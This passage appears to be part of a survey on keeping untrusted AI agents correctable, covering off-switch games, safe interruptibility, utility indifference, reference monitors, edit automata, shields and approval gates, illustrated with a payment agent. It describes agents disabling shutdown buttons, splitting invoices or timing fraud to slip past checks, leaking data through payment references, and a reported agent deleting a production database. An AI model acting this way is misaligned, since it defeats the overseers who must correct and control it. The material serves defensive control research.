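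Designers cannot solve the problem by keeping the agent permanently unsure. In the researchers' calculations, an agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Uncertainty beyond that point made it more willing to wait but less useful, and it lost more usefulness when it had more actions to choose from.

The game also assumes that nothing is lost by asking. A perfect clerk adds 4 to the value of the transfer when the agent is 60 per cent sure, but only 0.5 when it is 95 per cent sure. If each minute of delay subtracts 0.5, as in the earlier example of the unmatched invoice, a one-minute wait cancels the gain from asking when the agent is 95 per cent sure.

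Finally, the person is the agent's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with another source may disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. If the payment agent could learn the truth by telephoning the supplier, bypassing the clerk would be worth 6 and asking the clerk would be worth 6 − 10*e*, so bypassing would be better at any error rate above zero. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore describes deference as dependent on where the agent can get information, as well as on whether its confidence is well founded.

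### If the goal itself contains a mistake

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that the agent's uncertainty may not cover the mistake its designers have made. In his example, only the person knows the value of *θ*, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52*θ* and a safe one is worth 1, but there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer's sign error makes the system calculate the risky action's value as 2 + 52*θ*. This is more than 1 for either value of *θ*, so the faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person orders. There is a 0.05 probability that the system is faulty and *θ* is 1, which causes a loss of 50 and lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the person loses on average under any strategy.

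Adding a shutdown button does not help, because the faulty system has no incentive to obey it. The system is uncertain about *θ*, but the error is in the formula, which it treats as correct.

Carey then hard-codes the system to shut down when told to. The person orders the safe action first and orders a shutdown if the system does something else. A working system earns 1 and a faulty one stops at 0, so the average is 0.9. The average is negative again if the system can avoid the situation in which the button works, because the faulty system will avoid it.

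A shutdown button is for cases where all other assurances have failed. Carey therefore wants shutdown to depend on one small module that engineers have verified, rather than on a correct description of everything the person might value. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the off-switch result requires an agent that is already trying to optimize a human's utility, and that building one is a difficult open problem.

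### Whether obedience is desirable

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that some disobedience is justified. Their robot receives a series of orders, infers from them what the person wants, and acts on that estimate. They prove that the best such robot does at least as well on average as one that follows every order, and that the two behave identically only if the person is perfectly rational. Any advantage comes entirely from the orders the robot disobeys. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but should not let a child turn on manual mode by accident.

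This proof assumes that the robot has the right model of what people care about. In simulations, a robot whose model lacked some relevant features was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than one that obeyed blindly. Irrelevant extra features made the robot more obedient and did no lasting harm. A payment agent whose model covers discounts and due dates but not fraud would have the more dangerous flaw, because it might treat the clerk's cancellations as mistakes.

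Milli and colleagues suggest a test for whether a robot's model is missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and records how often it would have obeyed if it had relied on its own model, given only one order. If the rate is too low, the model is probably missing features, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, the test improved results for robots with missing features and did not disadvantage the others in the long run.

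Carey replies that a system that guards against only some kinds of modelling error remains incorrigible when it makes other kinds. His criticism seems right for a safeguard of last resort. But the two papers disagree more about the long-term aim than about present practice, since Milli and colleagues also want robots to err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable. If the agent is untrusted, the company would have to run the test itself.

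### When each side has private information

In the original game, the person knows everything the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the rational person and the shared goal but gives each side some private information. In the paper's example, an agent has obtained code to delete a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the agent knows which version the code was written for. The four combinations are equally likely.

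| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, a perfectly rational user does best by refusing on version 1.0 and approving on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The user's average payoff rises to 1.75 if the agent runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, because the older code does little harm on the wrong computer.

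Giving the user more information or letting the agent send a limited message are obvious ways to encourage deference, but both can make it rarer. In a variant with three versions, when the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the agent always asks. When the user sees the whole number, the best arrangement is for the agent to run one kind of code without asking, which raises the average payoff from 1 to about 1.33. The extra information lets the pair sort the cases better, and the better sorting happens to involve fewer questions.

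If the agent can pass on everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss. In the model, the agent's messages are honest because both sides receive the same payoff. A company with an untrusted agent cannot assume that the agent's reports are honest, so full reports would not guarantee that deferring is lossless.

Carey and Everitt (2023) prove in *Human Control* that a value-learning agent of this general kind never stays on when a vigilant person would have asked it to shut down, provided that four conditions hold. Two of these are that the agent knows what the person has observed and that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown. A clerk who occasionally cancels a legitimate payment may violate the condition on unnecessary shutdowns.

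### Learning from interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error raises another problem, because it also learns from people's interventions. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time. If the robot is outside when it rains, an operator shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. The robot may learn to stay indoors, which nobody intended. If it can disable its off button, it may learn to do that instead.

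Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a period in which the agent follows a policy the operator imposed. Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if, despite these periods, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Whether an agent has this property depends on its learning rule. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the future reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target:

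Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), taken over all actions a′

Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action actually taken next

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and *γ* is the weight on future rewards. During an interruption, the operator chooses the next action. Sarsa includes that action's poor result in the value of the step that led there, so the agent learns to avoid situations in which people intervene. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the new situation, whether or not the agent takes it.

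The researchers illustrate the difference with an example in which each reward counts half as much as the one before. The first task gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, for a total value of 1.8. The second gives 1 at every step, for a total of 2, but passes through a situation where the operator can force a step with no reward. If interruptions succeed there at least half the time, the second task is worth at most 1.75. An agent that counts interruptions as part of the task then chooses the first, where nobody can interrupt it. Similarly, a payment agent could learn to split large invoices because the clerk tends to stop large transfers.

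Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard assumptions, provided the agent still explores enough between interruptions. Sarsa is not, but it can be made so with a small change, which is to have the update during an interruption use an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the operator's. They also construct an idealized agent that learns to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate, and make it safely interruptible in a weaker sense. No computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the claim that very capable agents must resist shutdown.

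These proofs assume that the reward function is correct. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether all learning methods can have the property. They name policy search, which adjusts behaviour directly, as an unclear case, and developers commonly use methods from this family to train language models. An agent that learns to act as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to disable the button, but it also has no reason to repair a broken one.

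The two approaches also differ in what the agent should learn from a cancellation. In the off-switch game, it should learn that the transfer was probably bad, whereas under safe interruptibility it should learn the task as if the cancellation had not happened. A developer who wants both has to record the clerk's decision as information about the invoice without counting it as lost reward.

### Making the agent indifferent

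Utility indifference tries to remove the incentive to resist from an agent that plans ahead. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines someone holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The threat does not prevent misbehaviour, because it gives the AI a reason to seize the detonator or control the person holding it. Armstrong instead proposes an AI that is indifferent to whether the detonator goes off.

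Soares and colleagues develop the idea for a shutdown button. They want the agent to:

- shut down when someone presses the button
- have no incentive to prevent the press
- have no incentive to cause it
- create other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands
- otherwise pursue its normal goal

Simply giving shutdown a fixed score usually fails. Suppose an agent's expected score is 50 for its work and 0 for shutting down, there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will press the shutdown button, and disabling the button lowers the score by 1. The agent's expected score is 0.8 × 50 = 40 if it leaves the button alone and 50 − 1 = 49 if it disables it. If shutting down scored 100 instead, the agent would score higher when someone pressed the button, and might do harm to bring that about.

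The solution is to add a correction when someone presses the button. Let *U_N* be the score for normal work, *U_S* the score for shutting down properly, and *a* the agent's earlier action:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if someone presses it

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

The correction makes the two cases equally valuable on average. In the example, it adds 50 to the value of a shutdown, so leaving the button alone is worth 50 and disabling it is still worth 49. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent shuts down when it observes a button press, and that it will not give up even the smallest amount of value to change the chance of a press.

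The agent is equally unwilling to make any effort to keep shutdown effective. Suppose it writes a program to send next month's transfers, and including a working cancel function would take slightly more effort. The agent leaves the function out, so shutting down the agent does not stop the program. Raising the penalty for this omission in *U_S* does not change the agent's choice, because the correction compensates it for the penalty.

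The second defect is an incentive that Soares and colleagues call managing the news. An agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score from just watching the toss is 5. The agent can also build a small arm that presses its shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. With the arm, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. The correction makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm even though the arm doesn't affect the coin. A more capable agent might plan to do damage after any disappointing result so that people shut it down.

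Soares and colleagues think that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the second defect. They consider the first harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They also point out that "shut down" needs a definition, because an agent that stops heavy machinery immediately may endanger people nearby.

Carey found a further weakness in a simple version where the correction applies only once the system has reached the button. The system lets people shut it down if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but it avoids the button if doing so brings a slight net gain, for instance because it can reuse the button's hardware.

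### Later proposals

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function satisfies all five criteria of Soares and colleagues across a certain class of problems. In these problems, an agent can shut down and receive zero reward from then on, or tamper with its reward and permanently receive more than the task could provide. The paper proposes separate objectives in strict order of priority. If all objectives are added into one score, enough paid invoices can outweigh a shutdown order, but with a strict ranking the agent considers invoices only after it has satisfied the safety objectives.

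*Corrigibility Transformation* instead presents a way to modify any goal. According to the paper, the modified goal meets every criterion except the one about creating other agents, which an extension addresses. The method does not assume that the agent already serves a human's utility, but developers still have to get the modified goal into the agent.

Another proposal is to give a system the goal of being shut down. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that such a system would switch itself off if it learned to escape its operators' control, and that this would alert them to a dangerous ability. Soares and colleagues had objected that such a system may manipulate people into shutting it down, and the paper replies that the problem is not so serious. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) sketches a theorem that developers who use this goal will never create a dangerous system. The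 theorem assumes that for every dangerous set of abilities, some weaker set is enough to escape from an inner enclosure, and that developers will test a system with abilities between the two sets before building anything stronger. The theorem would not apply if a dangerous ability such as manipulation appeared before the ability to escape the enclosure.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) changes the requirements so that an agent must comply with shutdown requests in specified circumstances. It also drops the rule against causing them, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage a shutdown request.

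None of these results establishes which goals a trained system will have, and *The Veto Variable* describes that question as unsettled. It reports Paul Christiano's argument that training which rewards deference and penalizes avoiding shutdown could make corrigibility stable, with the system helping to correct its remaining errors. It also cites a study by Joe Carlsmith that leaves open whether training produces systems that scheme to protect their goals.

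### What an operator can use

The manager of the payments office cannot see whether training produced an agent with any of these goals, and good behaviour is weak evidence that it did. An agent with the intended uncertainty waits for the clerk, but so does an agent with the wrong goal if it expects the clerk to approve or expects an inspection to catch it acting without approval. Even an agent that works exactly as in the off-switch game could defer for a year and then stop deferring because it has become more confident.

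Some of the findings help anyway. If training and clearer invoices reduce the clerk's errors from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, an agent that is 95 per cent sure of a transfer gains by asking, because waiting is worth 9.3 and acting is worth 9. Even if the agent has other goals, the more accurate clerk stops more fraud. The manager can also ask the developer how cancellations are used in the agent's training, and object if they simply lower its score.

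Carey's example supports putting the stop in a small, checked component, such as the bank's approval rule, and closing the routes around it. The successor problem in utility indifference suggests that when the clerk revokes the agent's access, the revocation should also cover every program, account and scheduled payment the agent has set up.

Soares and colleagues warn against relying on restraints. They argue that if a system searches for ways around its limits, something has gone wrong even if the search fails, and that designers should build a system that never starts searching. That is a good aim for developers, but an operator usually receives a finished agent. If the operator cannot confirm that better goals have made its agent safer, it should not cut its spending on outside safeguards.

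## Blocking and rewriting actions before they take effect

The bank server that rejects unapproved transfers is a simple enforcement monitor, a component outside the agent that receives each action before it takes effect and can stop or change it. Computer scientists have studied such monitors for more than fifty years, and they assumed early on that the monitored program might be hostile. They have also worked out which rules a monitor can and cannot enforce, however well it is built.

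### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), the report of an expert panel, concluded that no commercial system was safe enough for this. Designers had assumed that any violation would be an accident, so their controls limited the effects of errors but could not withstand an attack. The panel instead assumed a malicious user who has legitimate access and can run any program.

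It proposed the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of permissions. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each resource. In the payments office, the agent's row might allow it to read invoices and submit transfers, but not to edit the list of suppliers.

Anderson sets three requirements for the mechanism that does the checking:

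- It must always be invoked, so that no action avoids the check.
- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

If some programs are allowed to skip the check, they count as part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two requirements. For example, if the bank exempts its overnight batch program from the 500-euro limit, the company has to trust that program as much as it trusts the limit.

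Anderson shows how a widely used operating system, GCOS III, failed all three. The hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but programs read and wrote data through the operating system, most of which ran with that check suspended. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely, and testers had already broken into it. Even if they had failed, this would have proved little, because such tests cannot establish that a system has no flaws.

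The size requirement also rules out a large language model as a reference monitor, because nobody can analyse one completely. A monitor can take a model's output into account, but the company then has to treat that output as fallible.

The reference monitor does not establish who is using the system, so a fraudster who logs in as the clerk gets all the clerk's permissions.

### Monitors that can only halt a program

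Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce if it observes a program step by step and can respond to a violation only by halting the program. The paper describes the monitor as a security automaton, which has a set of states and a list of the steps it allows in each. If the current state allows the program's next step, the program takes that step and the automaton moves to its next state. Otherwise, the automaton halts the program.

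One of his examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which might prevent a leak. The automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in "no file read", where it allows everything, and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. From then on it allows everything except sending.

Schneider proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A property is a rule that people can judge by looking at one run of the program at a time. It is a safety property if a violation can never be repaired. If *σ* is a sequence of actions and *P*(*σ*) means that the sequence obeys the rule, then:

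if not P(σ), then not P(σ′) for every longer sequence σ′ that begins with σ

The rule "Never pay more than 500 euros without approval" is a safety property because once the agent has paid 800 euros without approval, no later action can undo the violation. "Pay every approved invoice eventually" is not a safety property, because the agent can always pay an outstanding invoice later.

The limit arises because the monitor cannot predict what the program will do next. Suppose a run breaks the rule now but would comply after one more step. If the monitor halts the program, it may block a run that would have complied, but if it lets the program continue, the program may end before taking that step, leaving the rule broken.

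Schneider illustrates this with a seller who has to provide a service once a customer has paid. An automaton can stop the seller from doing anything else first, but the seller can still remain idle. Similarly, a monitor can stop the payment agent from starting a new batch before reporting on the last one, but it cannot make the agent write the report.

Some rules are not properties, because they depend on what the program would have done in other circumstances. Suppose the agent has read the payroll and then writes "4471" in the reference line of a transfer. The number could be an invoice number or someone's salary. To tell whether the payroll influenced it, the company would need to know what the agent would have written if the payroll had been different, and no single run contains that information. The company can instead enforce a stricter rule, for instance that an agent that has opened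 the payroll may not send transfers. This prevents the leak but also blocks harmless payments, and in the extreme case a monitor prevents every leak by permitting nothing.

Halting monitors combine easily. If several check the same program, they enforce all of their rules, so the company can add a rule about suppliers without changing the rule about amounts.

### Monitors that can edit

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) treats the monitor as an editor that receives the program's stream of actions and may change it before passing it on. It judges the monitor by two standards. *Soundness* means that everything the monitor lets through obeys the rule. *Transparency* means that if the program's actions already obey the rule, the monitor preserves their meaning. A monitor that blocks every transfer is sound but not transparent, and the reverse is true of one that lets every transfer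 through.

Besides halting a program, an editing monitor can suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert an action. For example, if a program tries to log in without authentication, the monitor drops the attempt. The program can still log in properly afterward, and if it doesn't, no forbidden login has happened. To illustrate insertion, Ligatti and colleagues imagine a San Francisco cable car whose passengers must show a ticket before or after boarding. When someone boards without having shown a ticket, the monitor inserts a ticket-showing action, which does no harm if the passenger shows the ticket again later.

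A monitor that can both suppress and insert actions is an edit automaton. Suppose a bank carries out each transfer in two steps, a debit from the company's account and a credit to the supplier's. The rule is that a credit for the same amount must immediately follow each debit, and no credit may occur without its debit. A debit alone breaks the rule, but the matching credit repairs it, so the rule is not a safety property. The table shows which actions three monitors let through.

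| What the program attempts | Halting monitor that allows debits | Halting monitor that blocks debits | Edit automaton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debit 2,000, credit 2,000 | Debit 2,000, credit 2,000 | Nothing | Debit 2,000, credit 2,000 |
| Debit 2,000, then the connection drops | Debit 2,000 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Debit 2,000, credit 1,500 | Debit 2,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

The halting monitor that allows debits is not sound, because when the wrong credit arrives it can only stop, and by then 2,000 euros have left the company's account without reaching anyone. Blocking debits is sound but prevents every legitimate transfer. The edit automaton records the debit without carrying it out. When the matching credit arrives, it lets both take effect. If something else arrives, it discards the debit, and if the connection drops, the debit never takes effect. An interrupted transfer therefore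 changes neither account. Databases protect transactions in a similar way.

To do this, the edit automaton must be able to both suppress and insert actions. With suppression alone, it could not bring back the debit it had held. A monitor that could only insert actions might add the credit itself as soon as it detected the debit, but the program's own credit would then pay the supplier a second time unless the monitor halted the program, which would prevent all its later transfers.

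Ligatti and colleagues prove that a monitor modeled as an edit automaton can enforce any property of finite runs by holding all actions until the run so far satisfies the property, and then releasing them. The proof assumes that the monitor can observe, hold and later carry out every relevant action. This assumption may fail if, for instance, an action needs a password that the monitor does not have.

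Two monitors can both be sound and transparent yet respond differently to a violation. Suppose the agent sends a debit without a credit and then ten complete transfers. No later action can repair this run, so the monitor in the general proof holds back all ten transfers. A programmer would more likely write a monitor that discards the lone debit and lets the transfers through. Both monitors are sound, and both are transparent because transparency only concerns runs that obey the rule throughout. *Do you really mean what you actually enforced?* identifies this kind of difference between the edit automata that people write and those constructed in the theorems. A company that orders a monitor should therefore specify both what counts as a violation and what the monitor should do after one.

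### When the agent needs an answer before it continues

Holding an action back works only if the program can carry on without its effect. *Using Edit Automata for Rewriting-Based Security Enforcement* (Ould-Slimane, Mejri and Adi, 2009) gives an example of a program that increases a number from 4 to 5 and then sends the number if it is greater than 4. The rule requires the program to send the number immediately after increasing it. The monitor holds back the increase until the program tries to send the number. But the number is still 4, so the program never sends it, and the monitor has prevented a run that would have obeyed the rule.

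The payment agent could have the same problem if it checks the account balance after each debit and sends the credit only if the balance has fallen. When a debit is held, the balance doesn't fall, so the agent never sends the credit.

Ould-Slimane and colleagues solve the problem by rewriting the program beforehand so that its tests assume the held actions have happened. In the example, the program would test whether the number plus one is greater than 4. An engineer must be able to find and change the program's tests, and a language model does not encode its decisions as tests of that kind. The monitor could instead show the agent a false balance, but then every other view of the account would have to match.

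Ligatti and colleagues use a stricter standard, *precise enforcement*, which they regard as the usual one for interactive programs, which need a result from one action before they can continue. If a run obeys the rule, the monitor must let each action through before it processes the next. Under this standard, if the program can attempt actions in any order, halting, suppressing, inserting and editing monitors all enforce exactly the safety properties, so the ability to edit adds no enforcement power.

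An agent that reads the result of each request before choosing the next one is an interactive program in this sense, and a company cannot assume that an untrusted agent will make its requests in any particular order. The company should therefore expect to enforce only safety properties for much of what the agent does. It can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the actions available to the agent. If the bank provides a single "transfer" operation that performs the debit and the credit together, there is no half-finished state, and the monitor only has to allow or refuse the operation.

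Editing a program's actions is still useful because it lets work continue after an action is refused. Ligatti and colleagues describe programs that acquire a resource, use it at most twice and then release it. When the resource becomes overloaded, its owner wants to allow only one use. A monitor that suppresses the second use lets the program go on to release the resource, whereas halting the program at that point would leave the resource locked. People can therefore direct the program to some extent without its cooperation.

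### Events that a monitor can only observe

Some safety properties are unenforceable. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The rule is a safety property because a violation cannot be undone, but the monitor cannot prevent a violation by halting the program, since time continues to pass. The monitor could enforce the rule if the limit were set in program steps instead of seconds, because halting the program would stop the count.

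In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues built a general theory on the difference between events that a monitor can prevent and those that it can only observe. The passing of time is only observable, as are most administrative changes made elsewhere, such as giving a user a new role. A rule is enforceable only if each violation is final and results from an event that the monitor can prevent.

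For example, a monitor can enforce a rule that nobody may log in for three minutes after a failure. It cannot prevent the failure, but it can observe it and then refuse logins. The monitor cannot enforce a rule that every request must be followed by a delivery within three minutes, because the rule is broken when the third minute ends, and the monitor cannot stop time from passing.

Two rules in the payments office differ in the same way. A monitor that can refuse transfers can enforce "Send no money to a supplier in the two days after its bank details change", even if the supplier makes the change and the monitor only receives a notice of it. It can't enforce "Pay every invoice within 30 days" by refusing transfers. A monitor with its own access to the bank could pay an outstanding invoice on the last day, but it would be doing part of the agent's job.

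A monitor may be able to prevent an event at first but only observe it later, for example once a separate payment service has accepted a transfer. The company therefore has to place its monitor before the last point at which someone can prevent the harm.

Engineers can check whether some rules are enforceable before they build anything. Basin and colleagues show that if a finite-state machine can express a rule, a computer can decide whether the rule is enforceable and, if it is, generate a monitor to enforce it, although the calculation may become very large. For some more expressive rule languages, no program can decide enforceability in every case.

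### Shielding a learned controller

Halting is a poor response when stopping is dangerous, as it may be for a car on a motorway. Alshiekh and colleagues introduced shielding in 2018 for controllers that learn by trial and error. A shield either limits the controller to safe actions or replaces any unsafe action it chooses with a safe one. Engineers compute the shield in advance from a written safety rule and a model of how the environment can respond.

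The shield has to intervene before a violation becomes unavoidable. Suppose a learned controller fills a tank that must never hold more than 100 litres. Water flows in at 5 litres a second and keeps flowing for two seconds after the order to close the valve. A monitor that waits until the tank is full will let in 10 litres too many. The shield therefore orders the valve to close by the time the tank holds 90 litres. In general, it allows an action only if some safe action will always be available afterwards.

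Engineers can build a shield without understanding the controller, which makes the method attractive for neural networks, but they need to understand the environment. If the valve sometimes takes three seconds to close, the shield's limit of 90 litres is wrong, and the tank overflows even though the shield works as designed. Tanks and valves are fairly easy to model, but nobody has a comparable model of how banks, suppliers and colleagues will respond to everything an office agent might do.

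### Rules and approval gates for language-model agents

The software that carries out a language model's requests is a natural place for a monitor. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the "harness" and lists approval gates and permissions among the parts of its design.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders or services the agent may use. Fifteen ask for approval of individual actions while the agent is running, and fourteen let users write rules. None uses intent anchoring, in which a second model judges whether each action fits the user's request, although researchers have published several versions of it.

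Written rules range from formal code to ordinary sentences. A formal rule might allow the agent to read any file in one folder. Software can check this instantly for every file, regardless of what the agent claims about its purpose. Many systems instead let users write plain-language rules in a file that the agent reads. The agent then interprets the rules and applies them to itself, which Wang and colleagues consider no better than asking it to promise to behave. Such a file does not meet Anderson's requirements for a monitor.

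Most people find formal rules hard to write, so developers have tried using language models to write them. AgentSpec is a system for enforcing such rules on agents. Wang and colleagues report that automatically generated rules for AgentSpec had a recall of 70.96 per cent, which they take to mean that nearly 30 per cent of the necessary constraints were missing. This figure does not measure how reliably the rules are enforced. Even a monitor that applies its rules without error can let through an action that no rule covers, and a capable agent might find such gaps.

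Approval gates have a different drawback. Wang and colleagues describe how a single request to reorganize a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts, one for each file change, command or outside call. They compare the effect to browser security warnings, where users clicked through more than 90 per cent without reading them. That figure does not measure how people treat agents' prompts, but it shows how a gate can fail without a technical fault. If the clerk approves nine out of ten transfers unread, the gate will stop at most about one bad transfer in ten, however good the clerk's judgement is. An untrusted agent could make this worse by sending many harmless requests before a harmful one.

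The usual ways of reducing approval prompts also weaken human control over the agent. Each click of an "always allow" button, for example, permanently widens what the agent may do, and Wang and colleagues found no system with a principled way to narrow the permissions again. Broad permissions have already caused damage. In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database during a development task, which Wang and colleagues attribute to settings that gave it write access to live data.

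They conclude that human participation is indispensable, partly because developers of 21 systems have independently kept people involved. Their survey is good evidence of what developers are willing to ship, but weaker evidence of what works, because it did not measure how many harmful actions each method stopped. Developers may also prefer approval prompts because they are easy to build or because they shift responsibility to the user.

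### When harm lies in what an action means

All these monitors depend on the information they receive. Suppose the agent requests two transfers of 480 euros to registered suppliers, each with a matching invoice, but one invoice is a forgery that the agent helped create. If the monitor receives only the amount, the supplier and the invoice, it has no basis for treating the two requests differently. Under a rule against fraud, allowing both is unsound because one is fraudulent, while blocking both is not transparent because it stops a legitimate transfer.

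The difficulty can arise without forgery. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to delete all temporary files in a project folder. The command looks the same whether the files are leftovers or someone's only copy of last week's results. A person or system needs knowledge of how the project works to tell the difference.

Formal rules also depend on someone correctly matching their terms to real events. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if "send" covers every way of sending one, and some of these may be hidden deep in the system. The payment agent might have no e-mail account and still pass information to an outsider through the reference lines of its payments. A capable agent may look for such a route, whereas an ordinary program uses one because a programmer built it in or made a mistake.

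One response is to give the monitor more facts, so that it can detect a difference in meaning by checking form. If the warehouse records deliveries in a system that the agent cannot edit, the bank's server can require a delivery record for each payment. The forged invoice for goods that never arrived then fails the check. This does not help with services such as legal advice, which involve no delivery of goods to record.

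Another response is to have a second language model or a person judge the meaning. A second model can read the invoice and the correspondence, but Wang and colleagues point out that the text that misleads the first model may also mislead the second. Anderson's panel did not have to consider this form of tampering, because the attacker changes nothing in the checking mechanism and only has to write a persuasive letter. A person can also be deceived, though a clerk who telephones the supplier has a source of information independent of the letter. Trusted editing also seeks soundness and transparency, but it has no formal rule to check the corrected output against.

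Wang and colleagues recommend research on combining automatic filters with human judgement. Suppose the agent requests 1,000 small transfers a month, and two are fraudulent. A rule that holds every payment to a supplier whose bank details changed in the last 30 days might catch 15 transfers, including both fraudulent ones. The clerk can then examine those 15 carefully, which nobody would do for all 1,000. The rule selects transfers by their form, and the clerk judges whether they are fraudulent.

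An agent that resists may learn the rule and wait until day 31. The company can discourage this by also giving the clerk a random 5 per cent of the other transfers, chosen by the bank so that the agent cannot predict them. A single fraudulent transfer would have only a 5 per cent chance of being in the sample, but if the agent sent 20, the clerk would have about a 64 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

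## Handing control to a simpler, trusted system

Blocking an action is sometimes enough, as when a bank refuses a transfer and the account stays unchanged. But a car keeps moving when a monitor blocks its controller's commands, so something else has to steer and brake. Engineers therefore add a fallback controller, which is simple and well understood, to take over when the main one is about to leave safe conditions. The fallback has to take over while it can still prevent the harm, and most of the difficulty is in working out when that is.

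### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the best-known design of this kind, the Simplex architecture, in a 2001 article. Engineers often cannot verify that their most capable software meets its requirements, but they may be able to verify simpler software that does the essential part of the job.

Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting problem. Suppose an engineer has a fast sorting program that nobody can verify and a slow one that someone has proved correct. The list must be sorted correctly, while speed is only desirable. The fast program runs first, and it can rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or change any. A small verified program then checks that the list is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead.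 The output is therefore correct however badly the fast program works.

This solution needs a quick way to check the answer, and a controller's commands often have none. Nobody may be able to tell whether a particular movement of an aircraft's rudder is the correct one. Sha's solution is to check whether the fallback could still recover from the state that the command leads to. If it could, the command gets the benefit of the doubt. A Simplex system therefore repeats this cycle:

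1. The main controller, which is capable but unverified, proposes a command.
2. The decision logic works out what state the system could be in after that command.
3. If the fallback could recover from there, the command takes effect. Otherwise the fallback takes control.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft. The secondary controller uses rules from the older Boeing 747, which pilots had flown with for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

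Sha also counts people among the components that nobody can verify. After major surgery, patients may control a pump that gives them morphine when they press a button, and the pump has to be safe however they use the button. These patients aren't seen as opponents, but since the pump's safety doesn't depend on their reasons for pressing the button, the same design can also cover someone with bad intentions.

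The fallback has to run on time and work despite the faults its designers planned for, and the main controller must not be able to corrupt it. Sha considers accidental corruption, but a hostile controller might try to attack the fallback, so the separation between them has to be stronger. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) builds a Simplex system around neural networks and isolates the components with a hypervisor, software that divides one computer into separate parts. The paper reports tests of the system on an inverted pendulum and a small rover.

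### Recoverable states

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes states that break no safety rule now from states that are safe. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but no brakes can stop it in time. A state is recoverable if the fallback could take over immediately and keep the system within its limits from then on.

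In symbols, let *A* be the set of states that obey the safety rules, and let *φ*(*t*; *x*) be the state the system reaches if the fallback takes over in state *x* and runs for time *t*. The recoverable set is

R = { x : φ(t; x) is in A for every t ≥ 0 }

This set depends on the fallback. If the car gets better brakes, it can recover from more states, even if the wall and the main controller stay the same.

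*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 article, explains how engineers find such a set. They first write down the system's limits, such as a maximum engine speed. Then they look for a region inside those limits where the fallback can take over in time and bring the system to its target without breaking a limit. If linear equations describe the system well enough, they can calculate this region, an ellipsoid, with a Lyapunov function, a quantity somewhat like energy that never rises while the fallback is in control. The decision logic switches to the fallback at the region's edge, because switching at the actual limits would be too late to keep the system within them.

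### A braking example

Suppose an untrusted controller is driving a car towards a wall at 20 m/s. The fallback only brakes, slowing the car by 5 m/s every second. The decision logic checks the car every half second, so whatever it allows continues until the next check.

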